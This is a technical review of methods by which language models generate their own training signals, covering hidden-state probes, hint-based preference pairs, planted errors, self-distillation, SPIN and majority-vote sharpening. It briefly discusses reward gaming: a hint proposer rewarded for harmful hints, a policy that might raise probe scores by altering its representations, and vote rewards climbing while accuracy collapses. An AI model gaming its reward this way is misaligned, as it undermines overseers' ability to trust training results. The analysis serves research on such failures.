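Each layer of a model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers while the model stays fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. To compare two answers with hidden states h₁ and h₂, it computes σ(w·h₁ − w·h₂), where w is the list of weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with w·h as the reward. Training adjusts w to fit the predictions to a set of labelled comparisons.

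In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used probes to test whether models' hidden states encode the right verdict when the models give a wrong one. They tested 50 open models on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is worse. Even after averaging over both orders of the answers, the models' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Probes on the same models' hidden states reached 84.6%.

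The second figure overstates what the probes recovered. The worse answer on this test is usually the longer one, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes. The probes then reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This suggests that the models' hidden states held some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

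The probes' advantage over verdicts is also concentrated in tests with misleading surface features. Across eight benchmarks, probes scored 72.1% on average, compared with 62.5% for verdicts averaged over both orders. The verdicts did better on HH-RLHF, a set of ordinary conversations that people had compared, scoring 58.2% against the probes' 55.5%.

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) got similarly modest results on HH-RLHF with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same stack of layers four times for each token. A linear probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small neural network 64.7%. Always picking the longer reply gave 51.8%, so length alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy.

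Kirin had earlier reported 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for the network, and withdrew both figures after adding controls:

- **Order of the replies.** The test had always shown the network the preferred reply first. In a rerun the network scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped, because it usually chose whichever came first. Scoring every pair in both orders removes this bias.
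- **Separation of training and test data.** Each pair had produced two examples, one the exact negative of the other, and these could fall on opposite sides of the split. The linear probe was therefore answering mirror images of questions from its training. Keeping each pair on one side fixes this.
- **Truncation.** The second version of the work cut long conversations at the end, where the two replies differ, and so made 7.7% of the test pairs identical. This error had lowered the probe's accuracy. Cutting from the beginning restores the replies.

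Signals that need no training can also reflect something other than what they are meant to measure. Several methods look for invented objects in image captions by measuring how the model's attention or hidden states relate to the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) compared five of these methods with a rule that ignores the image and the wording, and assumes that objects mentioned later are more likely to be invented. On average over six models, the rule correctly ranked a random pair of one real and one invented object about 80% of the time, compared with 81% for the best internal method. Two of the methods, both based on attention, depended almost entirely on the object's position in the caption.

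### Where the labels come from

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes on human labels, and so did Kirin. Even if a preference signal is "already in the model", these probes relied on the labels to identify which of the many patterns in the hidden states corresponds to people's preferences.

A probe can make a small number of labels more useful. With 256 human labels, probes averaged 68.2% over 24 combinations of models and benchmarks, compared with 61.7% from telling the models to ignore length and position. Labels gathered for one model don't transfer reliably to another. On LLMBar, a probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram had fitted to other models improved a new model's agreement with people by 8 points, but slightly reduced it on two other benchmarks.

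Some probes need no preference labels. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) describes probes that use the difference between a model's hidden states for contrasting versions of the same comparison. These probes consistently did better than asking the model for a verdict, although probes trained on labels did better still where labels were available. A pattern found without labels may also separate the two answers cleanly without showing which is better, so that has to be determined another way.

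Another way to avoid human labels is to damage good answers on purpose. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear probe trained to tell image captions from altered copies. However, greater accuracy on this task did not always make a probe better at picking the best of a model's own captions. Retraining on verified captions from the model improved the picks but lowered the benchmark score. The most helpful labels therefore came from checking the model's actual mistakes, which the altered copies were supposed to make unnecessary.

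### Training a policy on its hidden states

Much of the research on "rewards" in hidden states does not use them to train the policy. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) and *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) both describe small reward models that use a model's internal states to predict whether its reasoning will lead to a correct answer. The first uses the prediction to select among samples, and the second uses it only while the model is answering. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the hidden states without changing the model's weights. Its controllers have at most 16,384 parameters and learn from ordinary preference pairs.

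Other methods train the policy but still need an external check on correctness. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe predicts the policy's expected reward on a problem. To reduce noise, training subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, which comes from a verifier. *Right Makes Might* (2026) proposes an extra reward for answers whose hidden states resemble one another, but only among answers a verifier has marked correct.

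Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes on a judge model's hidden states to label preference pairs for DPO. On LLMBar, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained on these labels preferred the right answer in 78.7% of test pairs, compared with 46.3% when trained on the judge's verdicts and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and the gain was about 1 to 2 points on a benchmark whose answers were less misleading. The judge was also a separate, larger model, so the policy was not learning from itself.

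In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with rewards read from its own starting model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. Probes flag claims in an answer that look false, and the policy keeps, retracts or corrects each one. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and this score is the main part of the reward. These scoring probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the policy to raise its score by changing how it represents text.

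All of these probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of which required a web search. The reward therefore imitates an external judge, but at a much lower cost. Computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written grades, on a scale from 1 to 10, for selecting the best of 256 attempts to fix a claim. The attempts selected using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

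The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained policy writing more accurate answers by itself. The rest came from the corrections, which require the probes to keep running after training. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded these results, so errors in its judgement could have inflated the measured reduction.

*Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents Latent-GRPO, a method that uses no labels. The policy writes a group of solutions to a problem, and the method takes the hidden state at the last token of each one. It scales these states to equal length and finds their centre, giving less weight to outliers. Each solution's reward depends on how close its hidden state is to the centre, from 1 for the nearest to 0 for the farthest.

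This amounts to a majority vote among hidden states. In the main demonstration, 913 of 1,000 sampled solutions were correct and their distance from the centre averaged 0.249, while 34 incorrect ones averaged 1.029. With so many correct solutions, the centre was bound to fall among them. On a problem where the model usually makes the same mistake, the centre would probably fall among the errors. The scale is also a problem, because one solution gets 0 even if all of them are correct.

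Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B reached 82.3% on GSM8K with this reward, against 79.9% with rewards based on the correct answers. The comparison looks unreliable. It would be surprising if rewarding agreement really worked better than rewarding correct answers. On MATH, training with the correct answers gave 42.1% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 55.6% for the 0.6-billion one, which suggests that something went wrong in the baseline. On a broader set of tests, Latent-GRPO raised the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model from 78.5% to 81.9% but lowered that of the smallest model from 39.5% to 37.2%.

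## How can a model write the better answer itself?

A model can create a preference pair by writing two answers under unequal conditions, for example with and without a hint, and the answer from the better conditions becomes the chosen one. Unlike grades, votes and probes, which rank existing answers, this method needs no ranking, but better conditions don't always lead to a better answer.

### Answering with and without a hint

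In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to check against. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a short hint. The generator, which is the model they want to improve, answers the request once with the hint and once without it. One example in the proposer's instructions is a request for a resignation email to a manager, with a hint to give thanks for specific experiences and keep the reason for leaving brief. The hinted answer becomes the chosen answer and the other becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the generator on both answers with the hint removed from the prompt, so it learns to write answers like the hinted one from the request alone.

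The proposer needs training too, since many hints change nothing. Its reward comes from a quantity called Hint-δ, which measures how much a hint lowers the probability of the unassisted answer:

δ = (1/T) × Σ [log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t)]

Here π is the generator, q is the request, h is the hint, and a_<t is the tokens before a_t. The sum runs over the T tokens of the unassisted answer. Suppose the answer has three tokens, with log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.0 and −0.3 without the hint and −1.5, −2.0 and −0.9 with it. The differences are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, so δ = 2.6/3 ≈ 0.87. On average, the hint makes each token about 2.4 times less likely.

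Real values are much smaller. In the first round of training data for Qwen3-8B-Base, the average δ ranged from 0.040 to 0.060 across different kinds of request. But these add up over a long answer. At 0.05 per token, a 300-token answer loses 15 in log-probability, which makes it about three million times less likely.

δ stays near zero if the hint is uninformative or the generator would have given much the same answer without it. Maximising δ therefore pushes the proposer towards requests that are hard for the generator and hints that change its approach. Two penalties discourage shortcuts. A hint loses 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200, and a request loses more if many others in the same batch resemble it.

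For the DPO data, Huang and colleagues do the opposite and keep only the pairs with δ in the lower half. They argue that pairs with a small difference teach finer distinctions. A hint with a very large effect may have given away the solution, or led to an answer that the generator would almost never write unaided, and DPO works badly on such answers.

However, δ is an imperfect test of whether the hinted answer would be unlikely without the hint, because it measures how improbable the hint makes the unassisted answer. If a model answers a request in English half the time and in French half the time, the hint "use French" makes an English answer almost impossible, so δ is high even though the model was already quite likely to answer in French.

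The choice of filter made only a modest difference. After one round, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 34.96% across seven measures when trained on the lower half of the pairs, 34.65% on all of them and 34.04% on the upper half. Before training, it averaged 33.95%.

The two gains that Huang and colleagues highlight are 3.74 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 5.21 points on AIME 25, a set of competition mathematics problems. They come from different models:

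| Model | Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.12% | 23.88% | 27.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 25 | 0.42% | 1.04% | 0.63% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.94% | 9.07% | 8.47% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 25 | 7.19% | 11.36% | 12.40% |

Two rounds raised the average score across all seven measures by 1.5 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. R-Zero, an earlier method that relies on majority votes, raised Qwen's AIME 25 score slightly more, to 13.34%, but made the model worse at following instructions.

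Qwen's mathematics gain is surprising because only about a tenth of its training pairs involved mathematics. Huang and colleagues think it learned to structure answers more carefully, and that this carried over to mathematics. Just 100 pairs produced about 40% of the gain, which fits this explanation and also suggests that the training brought out an ability the base model already had. Llama, which had already been instruction-tuned, improved much less on the same problems.

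### A hint can also mislead

Hint-δ measures how much the hint changes the generator's answers, not whether it improves them. Multiplying δ by the answer's length and averaging over many unassisted answers gives the KL divergence between the generator's answers without the hint and its answers with it. That divergence can be large whichever distribution has the better answers.

Suppose a generator is asked to name Australia's capital and correctly answers "Canberra". The misleading hint "think of the city with the Opera House" could change its answer to "Sydney". This hint would earn a high δ, and training on the resulting pair would teach the generator to prefer the wrong city. The proposer is instructed to write hints that improve the answer, but it receives just as high a reward for a harmful hint with the same effect.

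Keeping the half of the pairs with lower δ removes some of these cases, but not errors confined to a few words. If a hint changes one fact in a 200-token answer and lowers the log-probability of a single token by 4, δ is only 0.02. That is well below the averages in the Qwen training data, so the pair would probably stay in.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of the method, the gap between the best policy from training and the ideal policy is at most about ε + √η, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. More pairs reduce ε, while η measures the damage from pairs in the wrong order, which the theorem assumes is small. If hints often make answers worse, more data of the same kind will not help.

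The median δ rose from the first round to the second. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer was finding deeper weaknesses in a stronger generator. But the median would also rise if the proposer had only become better at changing answers, whether or not the changes improved them. Comparing a sample of the pairs by hand would help distinguish these explanations.

### Refusals written on instruction

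The assumption is safer when the extra context states exactly what the better answer should do. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to teach a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the video platform Bilibili to refuse unsafe requests. They compared two kinds of preference pairs, both with the model's ordinary response as the rejected answer. The chosen answer was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one the model wrote when instructed to refuse by a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

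Li and colleagues chose refusals written by the model itself over human-written ones. The model assigned the human-written refusals a low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose earlier skills. Li and colleagues report that the model's own refusals avoided both problems, but they give no figures for the comparison.

The wording of the refusals may also have mattered. In the example given, a user asks how to make a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal apologises and invites another question without mentioning viruses, while the model's own says it cannot give guidance on creating them. The human-written refusal would fit any request, so training could easily make it more likely in response to any prompt. A fairer test would compare self-written refusals with human-written ones that are equally specific.

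With this method, people don't have to write the refusals, but they still have to decide which requests deserve one. If the list of unsafe requests includes a harmless question, the model will follow the system prompt and refuse that too, and DPO will treat the refusal as the better answer.

### Making one answer worse on purpose

Making an answer worse is often easier than making it better. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, had a model add errors to its own image descriptions. Their method, APASI, has four steps:

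1. The model describes an image, and this description becomes the chosen answer.
2. A program selects about one sentence in five for replacement. The last sentence is twice as likely to be selected as the first, because models tend to invent more towards the end.
3. The program picks an object that the description does not mention but that often appears alongside the objects it does mention. It learns these associations from the model's other descriptions.
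4. The model completes a sentence about that object, such as one beginning "There is a dining table", without access to the image. The description with the replaced sentences becomes the rejected answer.

The original description may contain errors too, as long as the altered one contains more. Each new sentence replaces an old one, so the pairs don't favour descriptions with fewer sentences. But the program only checks that the object is missing from the original description, not from the image. If the image does contain a dining table, for example, training may discourage a true statement.

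An obvious objection is that planted errors are not the model's real errors, so learning to avoid them might not help. Lu and colleagues answer this by making the planted errors less realistic and measuring the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| How the rejected description was made | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.0% |
| Full method | 38.1% |
| No preference for later sentences | 39.7% |
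| A random absent object instead of a related one | 44.4% |
| Only the object's name swapped, not the sentence | 49.6% |
| No object supplied for the model to describe | 66.7% |

Training helped most when the planted errors resembled the model's own. Planting a random object gave about half the benefit, and swapping a single word gave almost none, probably because the result was too absurd to teach much. These results show that the resemblance matters and that APASI's errors are close enough to real ones to be useful, though they don't prove that the two match.

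The last row shows that training on pairs whose order is unreliable can leave a model worse than before. Without a particular object to describe, the model did not reliably invent anything false, so some of the descriptions labelled "worse" may not have been worse.

Increasing the training examples from about 23,000 to 130,000 further lowered the share of captions with invented objects, to 23.2%. RLAIF-V, which uses feedback from other open models, reached 20.8%. However, on a test of yes-or-no questions about objects, APASI scored slightly below the untrained model unless the prompt also asked for a description of the image.

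*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that planted text errors do not target how a model processes an image, and changes the image instead. In one kind of pair, the model writes the chosen answer with an enlarged crop of the region its attention focuses on, and the rejected answer with that region partly erased. In another, it writes the chosen answer from a clean image and the rejected answer from a noisy copy.

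On AMBER, Zhang, Li and colleagues' method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with invented content from 36.4% to 26.7%. Ordinary DPO on human corrections for the same collection of images and questions reduced it only to 34.5%. The preference pairs do not account for all of that difference, because the method also changes the loss. In a separate set of runs, removing the extra loss term raised the rate from 29.3% to 33.1%. The method also uses CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to set the weight of each kind of pair.

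### Choosing the size of the gap

A model may learn little from a correctly ordered pair if the difference between the answers is too obvious. To avoid this, APASI plants fewer errors in each round, replacing 60% of the sentences at first, then 40% and finally 20%. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) controls the gap with scores from a reward model, in several languages.

For each prompt, the model writes 64 answers in the language of the prompt. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average. If the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the rejected answer is the one scoring nearest to 4, even if another scored 1.

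CROCO's model generates its own answers, but the preferences between them come from Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate reward model built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B and trained on English preferences. The method does not need new preference labels in each language. It only needs the reward model to rank answers within a language, so it does not matter if all Danish answers score lower than all English ones.

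With another Qwen model as the judge, EuroLLM-9B beat its untrained version in all seven main languages, winning between 53.8% and 58.4% of comparisons. With a Mistral judge, the margins were mostly smaller, and aya-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, won slightly less than 50% of comparisons in Danish and English. The reward model and the more favourable judge are both Qwen models, so they may share some preferences. But the Mistral judge was less accurate on a test of multilingual judging, so its results are not necessarily more reliable. Training on pairs written by a different model gave smaller gains.

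Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also tried fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers alone. This lowered aya-3B's scores on a set of structured tests by 3.0 to 10.6 points, depending on the language, whereas DPO on the pairs changed them by at most 0.6 points. They attribute DPO's better result to the contrast between the answers in each pair, but the fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate 40 times as high, which could have caused much of the drop.

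### Revising an answer

A model can also criticise and rewrite its own answer. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in light of a written principle, and revised it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. An original and its revision can also form a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen answer.

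This works best when the principle describes a fault that is easy to spot, such as instructions for a crime. Mistakes in reasoning are harder to spot. As *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) notes, several studies have found that locating an error in a chain of reasoning can require explicit reasoning. A model that could not solve a problem may therefore be unable to find where its solution went wrong.

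Unaided revision can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and its revisions fix eight wrong answers but break six right ones. Accuracy rises to 62%, but if the revision is always preferred, six of the 14 pairs with one right and one wrong answer are in the wrong order. In the other 86 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so preferring the revision teaches nothing about correctness and may only teach the style of revised answers.

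Extra context helps a model recover from mistakes mainly when the context contains something the model didn't know. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from partial solutions that had failed, and reached the right answer 37% of the time without help. Adding a correct solution to the prompt raised this to 77%, and adding just the final answer raised it to 61%. An empty reference solution left it at 37%, and an unrelated one lowered it to 32%. The model was not asked to criticise its work, but the results suggest that simply prompting it again would add little.

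### Correcting each token

Self-distillation gives a separate correction for every token, whereas a preference pair marks a whole answer as better or worse, even if only a few words are wrong. It builds on context distillation, which *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) describes as training a model to imitate a copy of itself that has extra context. Because the teacher and student are the same model, the student does not pick up another model's habits, such as wordiness.

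Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used expert demonstrations as the extra context. The student receives only a request and writes an answer. The teacher receives the request and an expert's answer to it, and calculates its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. The reward for a token is

r_t = log π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

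where x is the request, c is the demonstration and y is the student's answer. This is one term of Hint-δ with the sign reversed. G-Zero averages these differences to assess a hint, while self-distillation uses each one to correct the student.

Suppose the student calls the wrong software tool. It gave the tool's name a probability of 0.6, but the teacher gives it only 0.1, so the reward is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. A closing bracket to which both give a probability of 0.95 gets a reward of zero, so training concentrates on the mistake. In practice, the method compares the probabilities of all next tokens at each step, so it also raises the probability of the tokens the teacher prefers.

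The formula follows from DPO's equation for the reward, with the current policy as the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration is close to the ideal policy, and they tested this on tool-use tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with a demonstration for each, but the demonstration gave it the correct tool call. The researchers also read 50 of its reasoning traces and found all of them valid, which is stronger evidence because it shows that the model was not merely copying. The model with a demonstration, which acts as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than a version fine-tuned on the demonstrations did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

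Shenfeld and colleagues report that models learned new tasks better with self-distillation than with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and forgot much less. In one experiment, a self-distilled model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas a fine-tuned model got worse at each skill once training moved to the next. The student trains on its own text, but what it learns still comes from experts. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method in which the context can be the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

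The student can't always copy a teacher that has more information. Suppose a partial solution could continue with either step A or step B. With one reference solution in its context, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and with another it gives the reverse. Under a common form of the loss, a student that sees neither reference does best by giving each step 0.5. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* derives this averaging effect in general and predicts that training can make the student less certain where the teacher relies most on its extra information. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* lists other known problems, including biases from the context and corrections that mostly concern style.

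### Preferring human demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, also starts with human demonstrations but turns them into preference pairs. For each prompt, the human answer is chosen and the model's own answer is rejected. After each round of training, the updated model writes the rejected answers for the next round. This ordering assumes that people still write better answers than the model does.

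*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rejected answers make no difference on average in a simplified version of SPIN, although they seem to add information by showing the model what to avoid. This version uses fresh answers from the current policy and replaces DPO's curved loss, −log σ(margin), with the margin itself, so every pair has the same weight. Each update then makes the human answers more likely, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does, and the model's own answers less likely, but the effects of the model's own answers cancel out on average.

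The second effect cancels out. The average gradient from the model's own answers is

Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

where each sum runs over all possible answers and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The probabilities always add up to one, so their total cannot change. For example, suppose a model has only two possible answers, A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and one parameter that favours A. A small increase in the parameter changes log π(A) at a rate of 0.3 and log π(B) at a rate of −0.7. The model writes A more often, but each A has a smaller effect, and the average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

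With a limited number of samples the cancellation is inexact, so the rejected answers add noise and take compute to generate. SPIN with DPO's usual loss is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning at the start of a round, when every pair has the same weight and the same cancellation applies. Later the weights differ from pair to pair, and the rejected answers come from an older copy of the model. Any advantage SPIN has over imitating the same demonstrations must come from those differences.

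## What can a model learn when no outside information enters?

A model's scores can rise when it trains on signals drawn only from its own answers. This seems to conflict with a basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for the facts about the world, M for the model after pretraining, and M′ for the same model after training on its own answers. Those answers depend on W only through M, so

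I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Training of this kind can preserve what the model contains about the world or lose some of it, but cannot add to it.

Few experiments exclude outside information completely. The prompts come from outside, and researchers often use problems with known answers to choose settings, as Prasad, Yuan and colleagues did with about 800 problems. But this information is probably too limited to account for the larger gains.

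Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the gains come from computation. A model can contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract, and the inequality does not account for the work of extracting it. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so they add no information, but finding 83 × 97 still takes effort. The same is true of the answers to many mathematics problems. But a model cannot work out the score of an old basketball game by training on its own guesses if the training data left no trace of that score.

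### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for training that moves probability towards the answers the model itself scores highest. This improves the model only if answers with high scores, or self-rewards, also tend to be better. The self-reward can be a written grade, a vote or a measure of confidence. Their theorems use the simplest choice, the log-probability that the starting model assigns to the whole answer.

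A model can need training to produce its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. If A has ten equally likely continuations, each of those complete answers has a probability of 0.06. If one continuation of B has a probability of 0.9, that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with A and so misses the most probable answer. Finding that answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method is fast on every example, although computing the probability of a finished answer is easy. Once training has raised the probability of the most probable answer above one half, greedy decoding always finds it.

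One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers, keep the most probable and fine-tune on it. Another is to use the starting model's log-probability as the reward in the KL-penalised objective behind DPO. The optimal policy is then the starting policy raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. With β = 1, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

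Both methods need the model to write its best answer reasonably often. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues measure this coverage by averaging 1/(probability of the best answer) over the prompts. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this average. A version of DPO that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement, but the proof assumes extra structure in the class of models and a clear gap between the best answer and the runner-up.

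Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, but did so on at least one task for every model. Correct answers also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, which sharpening requires. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes hurt, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the most probable answers were too short to contain the necessary reasoning.

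Fine-tuning on the selected answers kept some of this benefit without requiring 50 samples. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding before training. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers trained only the most promising combinations and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

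### What happens over several rounds

He and colleagues worked out what repeated sharpening does when the reward is a majority vote. Because this reward is either 1 or 0, the ideal policy for one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 1.5 × 2.72 = 4.08, or 80%. If the new policy then serves as the reference for the next round, the same step gives 92%. Everything depends on whether the majority was right:

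| Round | Correct answers if the majority is right | Correct answers if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

The growth continues only because the reference model changes. If the original model remained the reference, with the same β, the ideal share would stay at 80% however long training went on, which would limit both the benefit and the damage.

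He and colleagues prove that the loop converges to complete certainty in the answer that was most common at the start, provided that it stays the most common and every update makes some progress. On four problems, with 1,024 samples at each step, the most common answer grew from between 7% and 15% of the samples to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The paper only sketches a proof for rewards based on confidence, and the sketch does not cover self-certainty, so the broader claim that all such rewards sharpen the starting model rests partly on experiments.

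One of these experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a single problem at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. Across 25 problems, training made two incorrect greedy answers correct and one correct answer incorrect. On the other 22, it increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

Training on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong, and trained the model on each separately. The model began to answer two of the six correctly after training on a different one. It had also learned to answer these two when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. But this kind of transfer could help explain how a model can become more accurate than its original majority vote, as the Llama model trained with ScPO did.

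### Guarantees about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic theory of repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy is the reference, and the reward is the log-probability it gives its own answer. The theory's central quantity, κ, is the coverage average of Huang and colleagues applied to the current policy. If the top answer to every prompt has a probability of 0.01, κ is 100. Long answers can make κ very large. If every answer is 100 tokens long and no token has a probability above 0.9, each answer has a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, so κ is more than 37,000.

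Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what one round can do. Failure on a prompt means that the new policy gives its own top answer a probability of at most one half. In the hardest cases, any method fails on a share of prompts that is at least about

√(κ₀ log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the value for the starting model, |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from and n is the number of training examples. A starting model with four times the κ₀ therefore needs four times as many examples to reach the same limit.

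They then prove an upper bound on failure after T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

(1/(γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. Failure now means a probability of at most 1 − δ for the top answer. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 50, the expression in square brackets is 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two and 10.6 after three, and it levels off at 10.

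Extra rounds can at most halve the bound, so Fu and colleagues' conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model is much weaker than it sounds. The minimum that defines c includes the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that remains. A starting model with very low confidence on some prompts also makes c small, which raises the remaining term.

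A more basic problem is that correctness does not appear anywhere in these theorems. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital with probability 0.95 counts as a success. A model that gives the same answer to every prompt with complete certainty has κ = 1, the best possible value. The theorems help explain how a loop can make a model decisive, but they give no reason to expect it to be right more often unless its top answers were already good.

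### Early gains and later collapse

Gains from sharpening do not last in longer runs. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model did as well as a copy trained with the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising, because its samples agreed more and more often on wrong answers.

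The researchers repeated the experiment with four rewards based on confidence. They tuned the original reward and these four separately, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

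The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. Sequence probability, which favours short answers, produced very short ones. Token entropy and average log-probability produced repetitive text, because a model can raise its average confidence by repeating predictable tokens. Faults in the formulas partly explain the short and repetitive answers, but majority voting also collapsed, although it has neither fault.

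### When more votes do not help

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong majority label. The answer that the model gives most often may be wrong. Alternatively, the model may usually be right, but a small sample happens to produce a wrong majority. Drawing more samples reduces only the second kind of error. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of a wrong label is:

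| Samples | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 31 | 13% | 87% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

More votes make the label more stable, whether it is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that the sampling error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but the error from a wrong underlying majority does not shrink. They note that a model generally cannot detect this error without outside help, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one.

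In a run on the 30 problems of AIME25, only 0.8% of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's attempts were correct before training, so almost all the majority labels were wrong. During training, the share of samples that agreed with the majority approached 100%, while label accuracy stayed near zero. The model's own accuracy eventually fell to zero.

Where the initial votes are better, training mostly teaches the model to give the majority answer in a single attempt. On 500 problems from MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved after training about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had solved, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of those that its own vote had solved. Both also solved some problems that their initial votes had missed.

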